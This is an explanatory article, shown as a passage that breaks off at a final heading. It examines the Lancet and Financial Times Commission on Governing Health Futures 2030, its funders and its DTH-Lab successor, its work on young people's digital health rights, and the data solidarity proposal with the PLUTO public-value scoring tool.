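# Fondation Botnar and the Lancet and Financial Times Commission on Governing Health Futures 2030

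## Who paid for the commission, who sat on it and how it worked

The Lancet and Financial Times Commission on Governing Health Futures 2030, subtitled "Growing up in a digital world", was a panel of 19 experts that worked from October 2019 to October 2021. It studied the governance of digital technology, health data and artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, institutions and oversight that help determine whether they improve or damage people's health. The panel focused mainly on people aged 25 and under. The Lancet, a medical journal, published the commission's report online on 24 October 2021.

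Fondation Botnar, a foundation in Basel, Switzerland, that funds projects for young people around the world, was one of the commission's funders. On its web page about the commission, the foundation said it funded the work because more than three billion people are under 30, public policies do not reflect their priorities, and the governance of new technology has fallen behind the technology itself. The foundation does not say where its own money comes from, either there or on its page about the project that followed.

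A Lancet commission is a group of independent experts whom the journal convenes, usually for two or three years, to assess one health topic and recommend policy. The Lancet publishes the group's report if it passes peer review. The group has no legal powers, so its influence depends on the journal's standing and on what the members do afterwards. This commission called itself GHFutures2030 for short. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it was the first commission that The Lancet held jointly with the Financial Times. It was also the journal's first on digital health and its effects on children and young people.

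### The members and their method

The co-chairs were Ilona Kickbusch, a professor at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, and Anurag Agrawal, of the Institute of Genomics and Integrative Biology in Delhi. The other 17 commissioners came mostly from public bodies, charities and universities, according to the final report, *The Lancet and Financial Times Commission on governing health futures 2030* (Kickbusch, Piselli and colleagues, 2021). Soumya Swaminathan worked at the World Health Organization (WHO), Andrew Wyckoff at the OECD and Andrzej Ryś at the European Commission. Others came from the Red Cross federation, Chile's national research agency, an Israeli health provider and universities in China, Australia and the United States. Njide Ndili worked at the PharmAccess Foundation in Lagos, and Nanjira Sambuli was an independent policy analyst in Nairobi.

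None of the commissioners worked for a technology company, because conflicts of interest barred business figures from membership. The Financial Times instead held separate meetings for business figures, covering India in June 2020, China in September and Africa in December. It passed on what it heard to the commissioners, who decided what to use. Letting companies contribute without giving them a vote seems a sensible compromise, though outsiders cannot easily check how it worked. Kickbusch and colleagues thank the participants in these meetings without naming them, but name more than twenty youth organisations that joined a consultation in January 2021.

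The full commission met four times between October 2019 and February 2021 and split into working groups between meetings. The COVID-19 pandemic began a few months in and pushed most of the activity online. A secretariat of nine people at the Graduate Institute's Global Health Centre did much of the research, drafting and organising. It also had a youth team, which ran consultations alongside a large survey of young people. A side project with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, brought together published science fiction authors and young people in workshops to write short stories about the future of health.

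### The money

The commission's funding went to its secretariat in Geneva. The main funders were Fondation Botnar, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British health research charity. The Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation gave a further grant for more work with young people, and GIZ, Germany's agency for international cooperation, gave one for research on digital health in ten countries with young populations. UNICEF's Office of Innovation co-sponsored the survey and gave help in kind.

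Fondation Botnar's page about the commission does not give the size of its grant, and GHFutures2030's own account does not give an amount for any funder. These two sources therefore don't show what share of the cost Botnar covered.

The Lancet received no direct funding for the commission's work. The secretariat hired the Financial Times as a contractor for outreach and communication, which included a small website and the meetings with businesses.

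### Safeguards and overlaps

Commissioners served as individuals, not as delegates of their employers, and had to follow The Lancet's conflict-of-interest policy. Kickbusch and colleagues name the eleven outside experts who reviewed the report. The co-chairs, the secretariat and the report's second author, Graduate Institute researcher Dario Piselli, declared grants from all five funding bodies. Every other author declared no competing interests.

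Two of those other authors worked for funders: Miranda Wolpert at the Wellcome Trust and Michael Adelhardt at GIZ. (A third commissioner, Christopher Fabian, worked at Giga, a joint project of UNICEF and the UN's telecommunications agency.) The front of the report lists Wolpert's and Adelhardt's employers beside their names, but the declaration leaves these ties out. It also gives no information on whether either of them stepped back from discussions that touched on an employer's interests. No author worked for Fondation Botnar, though the foundation co-hosted some of the commission's online dialogues.

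None of this is evidence that a funder steered the text, and some of it would not have pleased the funders. In a passage on development aid, Kickbusch and colleagues note that Germany, the second-largest donor country, had no coordinated plan for digital technology across its global health work. On its page about the commission, Botnar presents worries about privacy and data ownership as holding back useful technology. The commission was much more worried about companies' collection of personal data and made it a central complaint.

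Some signs point the other way. According to a calculation in the same passage on aid, only about 1.4% of the G7 countries' bilateral aid, or $1.31 billion of some $95 billion a year in 2016–18, went to projects with any digital technology in them. Kickbusch and colleagues then recommend that donor countries write digital health into their aid strategies, which is work that an agency like GIZ does. The focus on the young is also Fondation Botnar's own. If funders had an influence, it was most likely on the choice of question. Peer review offers little protection there, because reviewers mostly judge how well a report answers its question.

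### What the commission meant, and what it asked for

Four terms carry most of the argument.

The commission used *digital transformations* to mean the many processes that build digital technology and data into all areas of everyday life, together with the changes that follow. It included advances in genomics, on the grounds that reading and interpreting genomes at scale depends on cheap computing.

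*Digital determinants of health* extends an older idea. Public health researchers use "determinants" for the conditions that make people healthy or ill, many of which lie outside medicine, such as income and schooling. The commission described three routes by which digital technology becomes one of these conditions:

- It acts directly, as when a clinic keeps electronic records or a person tracks an illness with an app.
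- It acts indirectly, through social, commercial and environmental conditions. An internet connection may open the way to education, for instance, and education to a better income.
- Access and skill matter in themselves, because people without a connection, or without the ability to use one well, lose out as services move online.

*Universal health coverage* means that everyone can get the health services they need without financial hardship. It is a United Nations goal for 2030, but when the commission wrote, at least half of the world's population still lacked full coverage of essential services. The commission wanted to rethink the package of publicly financed services so that it covers needs that arise from digital life.

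The *Health for All values* are democracy, equity, solidarity, inclusion and human rights. The commission used them as the test for any policy on digital health.

Kickbusch and colleagues acknowledged large gaps in the evidence for calling digital technology a determinant of health, and continuing debate about how the technology affects the health of populations, and of children in particular. They argued that where the risks are serious, governments should take precautions before the proof is complete, as public health authorities have done with other hazards. That is a reasonable argument for restraining a harmful product, but it is much less useful to a health minister choosing which digital service to buy. For that choice, the commission asked governments and WHO to gather evidence on "best buys".

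The commission also compiled a database of more than 110 digital health strategies and looked closely at ten from countries with large youth populations, presumably the research that GIZ paid for. It concluded that most countries' strategies did not aim at the greatest public benefit and almost never gave priority to young people's needs. Governments, it found, were not using their full powers over technology companies and were slow to agree on common rules with one another. From this came four action areas:

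1. Decision-makers, health professionals and researchers should treat digital technologies as determinants of health and deal with their effects, which includes closing gaps in access by 2030.
2. Governments should build trust in digital health by giving patients and vulnerable groups a say, protecting health and digital rights, and regulating the most powerful companies.
3. Countries should govern health data by the principle of data solidarity, which combines protection of individual rights with use of the data for the public good.
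4. Governments and donors should invest in what digital health systems depend on, such as trained staff and national strategies with costs attached, and put first the technologies that suit each country's stage of development.

The commission set an overall deadline of 2030, with earlier deadlines in 2023 and 2025 for steps it thought urgent or easier to reach. Most of the recommendations were for governments, which did not have to respond. Kickbusch and colleagues suggested that bodies such as the UN General Assembly and the World Health Assembly could follow progress, and that civil society groups, patients' networks and local officials could act as watchdogs.

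### DTH-Lab, the successor

A Lancet commission usually ends when its report comes out, but the co-chairs and several partners wanted to carry on, and Fondation Botnar paid for them to do so. The University of Geneva announced in a news release of 10 August 2023, *Lancet and Financial Times Commission transitions into a Digital Transformations of Health*, that the commission would become the Digital Transformations for Health Lab (DTH-Lab), a consortium to push for the report's recommendations. The lab is based in the university's Faculty of Medicine. GHFutures2030's *Introducing the Digital Transformations for Health Lab* says a Botnar grant of three and a half years made the lab possible. The foundation gives no amount for this grant either.

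*Research Projects pre-2025*, from Ashoka University's Koita Centre for Digital Health in India, describes the lab as starting with three core partners: the centre itself, the team in Geneva and PharmAccess in Nigeria. Ashoka and PharmAccess also contribute money or help in kind, as does the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. DTH-Lab's *Frequently asked questions* describes an initial steering committee of seven. Five of its members had served the commission: Kickbusch, Agrawal, Ndili, Rohinton Medhora and Aferdita Bytyqi, who moved from the secretariat to become the lab's executive director. The other two seats went to a young person, in rotation, and to the host university.

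One change in the rules is that the lab, unlike a Lancet commission, may form partnerships with companies. In a founding summary, DTH-Lab (2023) warned against "allowing commercially developed technologies to define" the digital future, so it presumably sees such partnerships as a way to influence companies. Allowing them also removes the clearest barrier that the commission had put between itself and the industry it wanted governments to regulate.

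DTH-Lab started with three aims: to design "digital first" health systems with young people, to promote governance that follows the Health for All values, and to address the digital determinants of health. Fondation Botnar's *DTH-Lab* now lists a fourth, "digital citizenship for health", which means equipping people to engage critically with the digital systems around them. The lab planned to find out what young people wanted, work out solutions with them, test these with governments in countries with large youth populations, and show whether they worked well enough to copy.

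The work the foundation has reported so far is mostly advocacy and publishing. In 2024 the lab helped draft and launch a WHO youth declaration on healthy and inclusive societies. In 2025 it published a policy brief on young people's mental health with WHO's European office and Poland's health ministry. It has also produced a glossary of data solidarity with the University of Vienna. The lab runs a yearly research fellowship for students and early-career professionals from low- and middle-income countries. The foundation's page is only a summary, but it lists no trial of a new service or rule with a government in India or Nigeria, which the lab had intended as its main testing grounds.

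The lab was still active in autumn 2026. DTH-Lab's *Unsafe by design?* advertises a webinar, co-hosted by The Lancet, to launch the journal's three-paper series on the digital determinants of health. The papers appeared on 5 October. *시민 전에 소비자부터 되는 디지털 시대⋯기업 설계, 정부 방치 [지금은 과학]* (정, 2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, described their core as a synthesis of 121 earlier reviews, with data on nine million people under 25. It linked addictive patterns of digital media use to common mental health problems, poor sleep and less physical activity. These are associations, and the researchers asked for more work on causes, but they argued that missing research should not delay preventive action. The commission had made the same case for precaution five years earlier. The researchers also called for a global treaty through WHO and a new international body to watch for harm from AI to young people.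 Hindustan Times' *Scale of digital media use and its harmful effects justify action now* (2026) also reported a call for coordinated governance, with young people's health and online safety as an immediate global priority. Ahn Do-hyun, a media scholar at Jeju National University, told iNews24 that the direction was sound but that these were still only proposals.

The lab's money is due to run out at about the same time. DTH-Lab dates its "first phase" from July 2023 to December 2026, exactly the length of the Botnar grant. As of early December 2026, neither the lab nor the foundation had announced a second phase on its pages about the project, or named anyone who would pay for one.

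## Young people's rights and their part in decisions

The commission gave three reasons for putting people aged 25 and under at the centre of its proposals. Health in early life shapes health later, so preventing harm in childhood can reduce illness and its costs for decades. Young people are also among the most vulnerable members of any society, so their health is a test of whether digital technology can serve everyone. Finally, they are the most exposed to digital technology. *A Review of Digital Health Strategies in 10 Countries With Young Populations* (Holly, Smith and colleagues, 2022) cited estimates that nearly 70% of people aged 15–24 were online, against 48% of the whole population.

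The argument from exposure is specific to digital technology, unlike the argument from early health, which would support spending on children in almost any health policy. But the exposure argument mainly applies to young people who have internet access. In the youth edition of its report, the Lancet and Financial Times Commission put home internet access among children and young people at 87% in high-income countries and 6% in low-income ones. For many in low-income countries, the more immediate danger is missing out as services move online. The commission wanted to address both exposure and exclusion, but its largest piece of evidence came from young people who were already online.

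### What young people said they wanted

That evidence was a survey on U-Report, a UNICEF service that polls young people through their phones and social media accounts. In October and November 2020, UNICEF asked U-Report's members four multiple-choice questions and two open ones, through a global channel and national channels in Argentina, Brazil, France, Guatemala, Myanmar, Serbia and Zambia. Kickbusch and colleagues counted 23,435 respondents in 176 countries, 95% of them from low- and middle-income countries. Of the respondents, 86% were aged 14 to 29, so some were probably above the commission's age limit.

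Of those who replied, 88% used digital technology for their health, most commonly apps and websites, and most often to get fitter. Half thought access to health information was the biggest benefit. Respondents worried most about inaccurate information, followed by privacy and becoming less active.

In the open answers, respondents asked for better internet access and better health care rather than more digital tools. They wanted stronger rules for technology but doubted that governments would act on their advice. Many wrote "I don't know" when asked to imagine digital health in 2030. Kickbusch and colleagues inferred that many had never thought about the subject, so some answers are probably first impressions.

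The survey excluded young people who were offline, because respondents needed a connection. Respondents had also chosen to join U-Report and to answer. Such people are more likely than others to look up health advice on a phone, so the 88% is almost certainly too high for young people in general. A larger sample would not have fixed this, because it would still have left out people without a connection. UNICEF and the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, estimated that two in three children had no broadband at home. Kickbusch and colleagues acknowledged the gap and asked for other ways of consulting young people who are offline.

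The request for connections and clinics is more believable, because online polling probably biases the results towards new tools. If young people who answer online polls put connections and clinics ahead of new tools, those without a connection are unlikely to be keener on apps.

### Six digital childhoods and ten conditions

The commission drew on consultations in poorer countries with UNICEF and the Red Cross federation to create six "digital childhood profiles" that describe how much young people's circumstances differ.

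| Profile | Access | What stands in the way, or what helps |
|---|---|---|
| Digitally excluded | None | The household cannot afford devices, and the area lacks the infrastructure |
| Digitally limited | One shared device | Others need the device, power is irregular and data is expensive |
| Digitally intermittent | Recurrent but irregular | Networks are distant or weak, and digital skills are low |
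| Digitally cautious | Regular | The young person or their carers fear online risks |
| Digitally consumed | Regular and excessive | Marketing and harmful content reach a young person who has little guidance |
| Digitally immersed | Regular | Risks remain, but skills and support help to manage them |

A digitally limited girl of 16 who wants advice about contraception might share one phone with her whole household. She has to wait her turn, and whoever uses the phone next may see what she looked up. Frequent power cuts and expensive data rule out a video consultation. If the health ministry offers an app, she will hardly use it, although official figures may count her household as connected. Text messages would be cheaper but no more private. A community health worker with a smartphone might help her more than either.

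Young people in the first three profiles lack reliable access, while those in the last three have it but differ in confidence, skills and support. A government that only provides access could therefore turn excluded children into "consumed" ones. This warning is useful, but the profiles are illustrative. The commission built them by considering how lives might differ on eight dimensions, such as income, disease burden and digital literacy, and did not estimate how many young people fit each one.

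With a group of young people, the commission also listed ten "enablers", the conditions a country needs if digital technology is to improve everyone's health. Two concern equipment: connecting every household, and connecting every health worker and clinic. The rest are about policy. Governments should:

- consider health in all digital policies;
- pay for excluded groups to take part in decisions;
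- design technology with the people it affects;
- teach digital health skills;
- check programmes against human rights;
- direct investment towards universal health coverage;
- let youth-led groups judge the rules independently;
- limit environmental damage.

A connected health worker would probably help the girl with the shared phone soonest. The commission intended officials to use this list to assess their own countries. But its report set no scores or thresholds, so two officials could disagree about whether the same country was ready.

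### Ten national strategies

Holly and colleagues checked whether governments were already planning for young people. They collected the latest digital health strategies of Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Liberia, Malawi, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. Between 60% and 69% of people in these countries were under 25. The researchers also interviewed digital health experts from all ten countries.

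All ten governments prioritised newborn, child and adolescent health in their general health plans, but none of the digital strategies gave specific consideration to children and young people in developing technology or managing health data. None mentioned involving them in writing or monitoring the strategy, and none mentioned the risks digital life might pose to their health. Only Malawi and Uganda set out an approach based on human rights.

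One likely reason for the omission is that nine of the ten governments drew heavily on a 2013 toolkit from WHO and the ITU, and global guidance did not specifically recommend that they reflect young people's needs and views. Most were also still putting basics in place, such as patient records and trained staff. The omission may therefore reflect the guidance more than any government's attitude to young people. The review covers only what ministries had written by late 2020, which may differ from what clinics did.

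Eight of the ten strategies have since passed their end dates, so governments have had a chance to write better ones. DTH-Lab's *Digitally enabled health systems that address the needs of young people* (2026) offers health leaders a framework for doing so. If ministries use it as they used the WHO toolkit, their next strategies could correct the problem.

### The rights the commission argued for

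The commission built its case for protection on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, the most widely ratified human rights treaty. In March 2021 the UN committee that oversees the convention adopted General Comment 25, which explains how the treaty applies to the digital environment. The committee wants governments to help children reach health services through technology and to stop the spread of material that damages their health. Governments should put children's best interests first when regulating digital health, use the law against known harms such as the marketing of unhealthy products, and make sure that every organisation handling children's data respects their rights.

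A general comment interprets a treaty and creates no new obligations. The convention covers only people under 18, so those in the commission's age group who are 18 or older have to rely on general human rights law.

Kickbusch and colleagues wanted to go further, with agreed international standards, regular assessments of how digital health projects affect children's rights, and better remedies when something goes wrong. They worried most about how much data companies and institutions collect about children. This collection can begin before birth, with pregnancy apps, and continue through smart toys, apps that track behaviour in class and monitoring software at school, often with no way to opt out. Developers market some of this tracking as child safety, but the commission objected that it treats children as passive objects of measurement and takes away their independence.

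Young people made similar demands in the Youth Statement and Call for Action, published separately from the report. The secretariat's youth team produced it with Wilton Park, a British forum for policy discussions, after consulting 26 youth leaders from 23 global networks and 22 countries. The youth leaders asked for digital health grounded in human rights, access and skills for all young people, and a role in everything from research to policymaking. They also wanted protection from commercial exploitation and harmful content, and the right to give informed consent before anyone shares their data. The demand for consent is slightly at odds with the commission's view that the rules on health data rely heavily on individual control.

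The commission said it wanted to avoid tokenism, and it used the statement in its passages on online abuse and consent. But leaders of global networks are practised advocates and are not digitally excluded themselves, although they may know the digitally excluded better than the average survey respondent does.

### Does taking part change anything?

The commission argued that young people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, and that their involvement produces better technology and policy. Only the second claim depends on evidence, and the evidence is weak. Raeside (2025), in *Advancing adolescent health promotion in the digital era*, described an overview of reviews that found 99 articles on the benefits of involving adolescents in health research. The benefits included better recruitment for the studies and new skills for the adolescents, but the quality of the evidence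 was poor because researchers seldom reported or evaluated the involvement properly.

Consultation with young people has continued. DTH-Lab's *Digital citizenship for health* describes a five-day session with them at the Council of Europe's youth centre in Budapest in February 2025. Fondation Botnar reports that the lab and its partners spent eight months on the WHO youth declaration, which contains ten calls to action.

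The Digital Health and Rights Project (2026) interviewed 46 young adults and four civil society leaders from Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam who had joined consultations on digital health, rights and governance between May 2024 and September 2025. The project welcomed the growth in consultation but warned that it could become "tokenistic", with young people present but having no effect on policy. *Youth engagement in digital public health*, a paper written after the commission's report, still described young people as having the highest stakes in digital change and the least structural power over it.

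### The long-term study

Kickbusch and colleagues also asked research institutions and youth organisations to launch a study that would follow young people in many countries over time. A one-time survey cannot show whether heavy social media use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. Following the same people shows which came first, though other causes can still confuse the result. It can also detect effects that build slowly. The commission left the study's focus, methods and partners to be decided later.

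The study does not appear to have started. Fondation Botnar does not mention it in its account of DTH-Lab's work. Banerjee and Holly (2026) repeated the commission's call in *Everyday Digital Technology Use and Youth Health* but did not mention any such project under way. They would probably have known of one, because Preetika Banerjee did the work on a DTH-Lab fellowship and Louise Holly is at the lab.

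They mapped existing research instead. They found 267 studies from 2014 to 2024 that had measured the same young people at least twice, three months or more apart. Only 40 of these, or 15%, came from low- and middle-income countries, where most young people live, while 76 came from the United States.

The main pattern was that young people who used social media compulsively, with loss of control and signs of withdrawal, had more depression, anxiety and loneliness. Frequent use alone was not consistently linked to these problems. Banerjee and Holly did not grade the quality of the studies, many of which were short and relied on young people's own reports.

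Existing surveys do not fill the gap. The commission pointed to the Health Behaviour in School-aged Children study as a model for comparing countries. EuroHealthNet's *Beyond Phone Bans* describes it as a large school survey of pupils aged 11, 13 and 15 that runs every four years. But each round covers new pupils, so the study cannot show how one child changes. Even in Europe, every country needs new data systems focused on children and adolescents, according to Germany's national youth institute, DJI (2026).

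### Online harms and age limits

Governments have acted without waiting for that research, and the commission did not want them to wait. It asked every government to adopt a national strategy for health and digital rights by 2025, with regulation to protect young people from online harms, a term it used broadly for illegal content, abuse, cyberbullying, discrimination and the effects of too much screen time. The recommendation did not include a minimum age for social media.

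Holly, Wong and colleagues (2023) developed the idea in *Optimising adolescent wellbeing in a digital age*, published in the BMJ, a medical journal. Their co-authors included the commission's co-chair Anurag Agrawal and the commissioner Njide Ndili. They objected that common safeguards leave too much to teenagers and parents. Consent pop-ups rely on people understanding long legal terms, and warnings about time spent playing are easy to ignore. They called for safer design, along with digital education for the risks that remain. They also praised countries, including Australia, that protected children within the digital world rather than keeping them out of it.

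An Australian law that took effect in December 2025 bans under-16s from holding social media accounts. Denmark's government proposed a minimum age of 15 in autumn 2025, and President Emmanuel Macron has pushed for the same in France.

The best argument for an age limit is that it moves the burden from families to companies, as the BMJ paper called for. Australia's law makes the platforms responsible for keeping younger children off and does not penalise the children or their parents. The platforms have also done little to earn trust. The head of Instagram told the US Congress in 2021 that the service "wasn't designed for" adolescents. The commission's case for precaution supports a limit at least as well as it supports milder rules.

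The case for participation starts with what young people have asked for. Before the UN committee adopted General Comment 25, researchers consulted 709 people aged 9 to 22 in 27 countries. Holly and colleagues reported in the BMJ that these young people wanted platforms to stop exploiting them and exposing them to harmful content, but also wanted room to experiment and to keep their access. They added that young people often find ways around even the tightest controls.

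In *Shifting focus to adolescent wellbeing and inclusive participation in the digital age*, Partridge, Todd and colleagues (2025) argued against Australia's social media ban in particular. They wrote with a panel of 14- to 18-year-olds from New South Wales, some of them young enough to fall under the ban. The group accepted that social media does harm, noting that more than four in ten Australian teenagers had a bad experience online within six months in 2020. But they called the ban a temporary solution that doesn't address the causes, and they wanted companies to be held accountable for their products. They also argued that the ban would harm democracy, because nearly 40% of adolescents wanted to engage with government decisions through social media and nearly 70% preferred to hear about government action there. The panel's members had applied for their places, so they were probably more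 interested in public life than most people their age.

Children have a right to be heard and a right to protection, and a government that consults them does not have to follow the majority. It could ask teenagers about an age limit, listen properly and still impose one even if most opposed it. In *Childhood is being reprogrammed by digital technologies*, Macron argued for regulation and age-appropriate design, and asked for long-term research and for young people to help shape the rules.

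Banerjee and Holly's findings support regulating platform design more than users' age. If compulsive use causes most of the harm, the obvious targets are the features that encourage it, such as unpredictable rewards and constant notifications. An age limit might still protect the youngest users while regulators work on those features, but it would do nothing for people aged 16 to 25, who would go on using the same platforms and who make up a large part of the group the commission set out to protect.

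## Data solidarity: the proposal for governing health data

During the COVID-19 pandemic, arguments about contact-tracing apps mostly set privacy against public health surveillance, a framing that Kickbusch and colleagues thought was misleading. They argued that people who treat health data as private property overlook how far one person's data also concerns others. But the pandemic also showed dangers, especially if governments keep emergency systems running afterwards or let the police use them. Meanwhile, technology companies, and in some countries the state, were gathering data and the power that comes with it.

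The commission proposed data solidarity. It used "solidarity" to mean a commitment, shown in practice, to accept burdens to help others with whom a person recognises something in common. In publicly funded health care, for example, healthy people help pay to treat the sick. Under data solidarity, people accept some risk from the use of their records so that others get better care. In return, society protects them and makes sure that companies do not keep all the benefits.

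The proposal covers both *health data* and *data for health*. Health data is information directly about a person's health or care, such as a blood test result. Data for health is other information that someone could use for health decisions, including weather records, phone locations and shopping histories. The wider category matters because an insurer may be able to use a shopping history instead of a medical record.

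Kickbusch and colleagues gave data solidarity three components: more control for people over their data, use of the data for the public good, and action against "data extraction", in which powerful companies or states take people's data for their own benefit. They attached two dated demands:

- By 2023, governments working through WHO should agree on an international taxonomy of health data, rules for sharing it, and technical standards so that different systems can exchange it.
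- By 2030, every country should have data institutions, such as trusts and cooperatives, that open up data for public benefit, protect rights and offer redress for misuse.

The taxonomy was meant to set levels of protection for different kinds of data. The commission hoped it could bridge privacy-based laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law, which gives the government more power to centralise data. Two years was very little time for that, and the commission thought a global consensus on digital governance was unlikely.

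### Whose control?

The commission wanted people to have more control as "active decision makers", but it also warned that current rules' emphasis on individual control probably gives people false expectations, especially where digital skills are uneven. These views are consistent only if control mostly means a share in collective decisions.

The institutions the Commission recommended differ in how much control they give people over their data. Members of a data cooperative pool their data voluntarily and keep control over its management. In a data trust, independent stewards decide who may use the data, on what terms and for whose benefit. If a drug company wanted the records of diabetes patients, the members of a cooperative could vote on the request, while patients whose records were in a trust would depend on the stewards. The trust might protect patients better, since few have time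 to study such requests, but it would not give them more control.

Kickbusch and colleagues admitted that the evidence on these models was "still poor", though they found the first signs encouraging. They counted Sweden's electronic health record as a public data trust because people can view their data and see who has opened it. This transparency is useful, but it does not provide independent stewardship. Another example, the International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative, was still being set up, and one of the commissioners, Amandeep Singh Gill, worked there. These examples add little to the evidence, which was weak support for asking every country to build such institutions within nine years.

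A few months before the commission reported, Prainsack (2021), who was sympathetic to cooperatives, also objected in *Solidarity-based data governance* that some of them foster an exclusive or even elitist solidarity within the group. A cooperative of well-connected patients could bargain well for its members without helping anyone else.

### Judging the use of data

Barbara Prainsack, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, has done the most to turn data solidarity into a workable scheme. She and four co-authors set it out in a short comment, *Data solidarity* (2022), and the commission helped pay for their research assistance. A month later they published a longer white paper, also called *Data Solidarity* (Prainsack, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2022).

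The white paper developed the case against relying on consent. People who face consent requests several times a day stop reading them. The right to control one's data then becomes a duty, and the people least able to carry it out lose the most. Consent also doesn't protect people who never gave any data. If analysts find that people who buy sports goods online default on their mortgages more often, a bank can use that pattern against any customer who buys sports goods.

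Prainsack and colleagues also rejected the usual legal distinction between sensitive and ordinary types of data. Ordinary data can identify people once someone combines it with other sources. Even data that does not come from people can hurt them, as when pollution readings lead insurers to discriminate against a neighbourhood. So they proposed judging each use by its public value and its risk:

| Type of use | Public value | Risk | What should happen | Example |
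|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Low | Governments support it with money or simpler rules | A hospital reuses de-identified urine samples to study disease |
| B | Low | Low | The user may go ahead but shares any profits with the public | A clothing company tailors advertisements to customers' tastes |
| C | High | High | The user must first reduce the risk to an acceptable level | A transport company tracks passengers' locations to plan its trains |
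| D | Low | High | The law bans it, with fines that deter large companies | A social media company looks for ways to make hateful posters more active |

Data solidarity has three "pillars": making valuable uses of data easier, preventing and repairing harm, and returning part of the profits to the public. To repair harm, the researchers proposed harm mitigation bodies, which would help people even if no one had broken the law or the victims could not prove who had harmed them. The public could receive its share of the profits through taxes or binding agreements.

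Prainsack and colleagues thought more control for individuals, the commission's first component, was important, but did not make it one of their pillars. Their scheme also weakens the case for the taxonomy. Common categories would still help computers exchange records, but if risk depends on how data are used, they are a poor basis for deciding how much protection people need. Kickbusch, the commission's co-chair, later co-wrote *Data solidarity* (El-Sayed, Kickbusch and Prainsack, 2025), which makes the same criticism of rules based on data type.

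### How PLUTO scores a use

The Vienna group built PLUTO, the Public Value Assessment Tool, to determine which of the four types a data use belongs to. It is a free online questionnaire that the group launched in October 2023. Users answer 25 questions about who is using the data, the benefits, the risks and the safeguards. One question only records who is filling in the form, and each of the others adds or subtracts points on a benefit scale or a risk scale.

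As Koesten, Gyarmati and colleagues (2025) explain in *PLUTO*, the software then rescales both totals to run from −1 to 1. The standard formula is 2(x − min)/(max − min) − 1, where x is the total and min and max are the lowest and highest possible totals. The two rescaled totals determine which of the four boxes the use falls in.

The researchers tested the tool on an invented company, Diagnosys AI. It wants X-rays and CT scans from a public hospital network, with codes in place of patients' names, to improve diagnostic software that it will sell. The case resembles real ones: El-Sayed and colleagues mention criticism of agreements that gave private companies large sets of British health service data to build diagnostic models. Matching the scenario to the points that the University of Vienna publishes for each answer gives roughly these risk scores:

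| Diagnosys AI's situation | Risk points |
|---|---|
| The public has no freedom-of-information rights over it | +3 |
| It has a procedure for answering information requests | −2 |
| Harm is moderately likely | +2 |
| It takes some measures to limit environmental damage | −2 |
| Groups protected by law face elevated risk | +5 |
| It does not tell the public about the risks | +2 |
| It takes no steps against misuse | +4 |
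| It assesses risks only ad hoc | 0 |
| The assessments inform staff but do not bind them | −1 |
| Lawyers and technical staff take part in the assessments | −2 |
| It does not monitor harm after release | +2 |
| It cannot stop the use at once if harm occurs | +3 |
| It has no complaints procedure of its own | +3 |
| **Total** | **+17** |

The last two questions in the risk score cover the kinds of harm and the response to complaints. On the benefit side, the company gets no points for being private or for selling a product, and it loses two points because people in poorer countries are unlikely to benefit. Koesten and colleagues designed the case as Type D, which the law should ban under data solidarity.

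The company could improve its result under the published points system by guarding against misuse, monitoring harm, telling the public about the risks in advance and opening a prompt complaints procedure. Those four changes would take off 17 points, cancelling the total in the table. They are worthwhile, but none would make the software more accurate for the groups it serves badly. With its benefit score unchanged, Diagnosys might move from Type D to Type B and owe the public a share of its profits instead of facing a ban.

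Some of the trade-offs are odd. A company that takes extensive measures to protect the environment earns −5, which exactly offsets the penalty for putting protected groups at elevated risk. For medical uses, the tool's most serious flaw seems to be that none of its 25 questions covers the size of the benefit. The nine that feed the benefit score cover matters such as the user's size and motives, and whether poorer countries, marginalised groups and future generations would gain. Software that doubled the number of tumours found could therefore score the same as software that found only a few more.

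### Who decides what has public value?

The developers set the points themselves, drawing on precedents and their own research, and checked the scores against their own qualitative judgments of real cases. When experts tried an early version, too many results came out as Type C, even when users deliberately answered for another type. The developers then rescaled the scores. This spread the results more evenly, but it also means that "high" risk starts at the middle of a scale rather than at a level of harm judged unacceptable.

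Koesten and colleagues later asked 12 non-specialists to use PLUTO to assess Diagnosys. The participants found the tool very easy to use, giving it an average usability score of almost 92 out of 100, though several at first took "benefit" to mean the company's profit. One said approvingly that "the tool basically does the ethical judgment". That ought to worry the developers, because the judgment is built into the points, which most users will never examine. The study tested whether people could use the tool and understand its results, but not whether the results were right.

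El-Sayed and colleagues concede that any score simplifies, that people disagree about public value and that the answers are partly subjective. They argue that a structured assessment is more consistent than unaided judgment, and that PLUTO is a prototype whose questions and points other organisations can change. The freedom to change them answers the charge that a team in Vienna is imposing its values on everyone, but a company could also use it to choose the points that suit it.

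Some experts at a workshop in Berlin also objected that the questions were biased towards users in rich countries, and the developers reworded them. Others pointed out that users can game a questionnaire when the points are public. Koesten and colleagues replied that PLUTO does not need to prevent this because it is for self-assessment and has no consequences, though a regulator that adopted it would need audits.

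That reply limits what the tool can do for data solidarity, which depends on bans, subsidies and profit-sharing. On PLUTO's website, El-Sayed, Prainsack and colleagues (2023) warn against making the tool the sole basis for any decision. The white paper had a better proposal for official use, which was to require more detailed evidence from large companies than from small businesses and charities.

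### A response from Cape Town

The University of Cape Town's *What is Data Solidarity?* (2025), a blogger's account, describes a reply by the bioethicist Nchangwi Munung to a lecture by Prainsack. Munung questioned whether the scheme suits countries where the state has little control over large companies. Prainsack had distinguished solidarity from data sharing, since sharing data with an exploitative company helps only the company. She had also insisted that companies must share their profits with the public as an obligation, not as charity.

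Munung argued that where a shortage of data holds back research, a company that shares its data responsibly may be acting in solidarity. Her example was the genetic testing that Investec and Mediclinic offer to clients in South Africa, which produces data that African researchers badly need. She also suggested that corporate social responsibility could be a realistic way to start getting something back from such companies where governments cannot easily tax or regulate them.

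The blogger worried about "solidarity-washing", in which companies choose the beneficiaries and take the credit. The risk is real, but Munung did not propose voluntary schemes as a substitute for binding rules. Her point seems strongest for the profit-sharing pillar, which needs a capable tax authority or enforceable contracts. A health ministry that can rely on neither could still require companies to share data if they want to work with public hospitals, which would be more binding than charity and easier to introduce than a new tax.

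### From proposal to law

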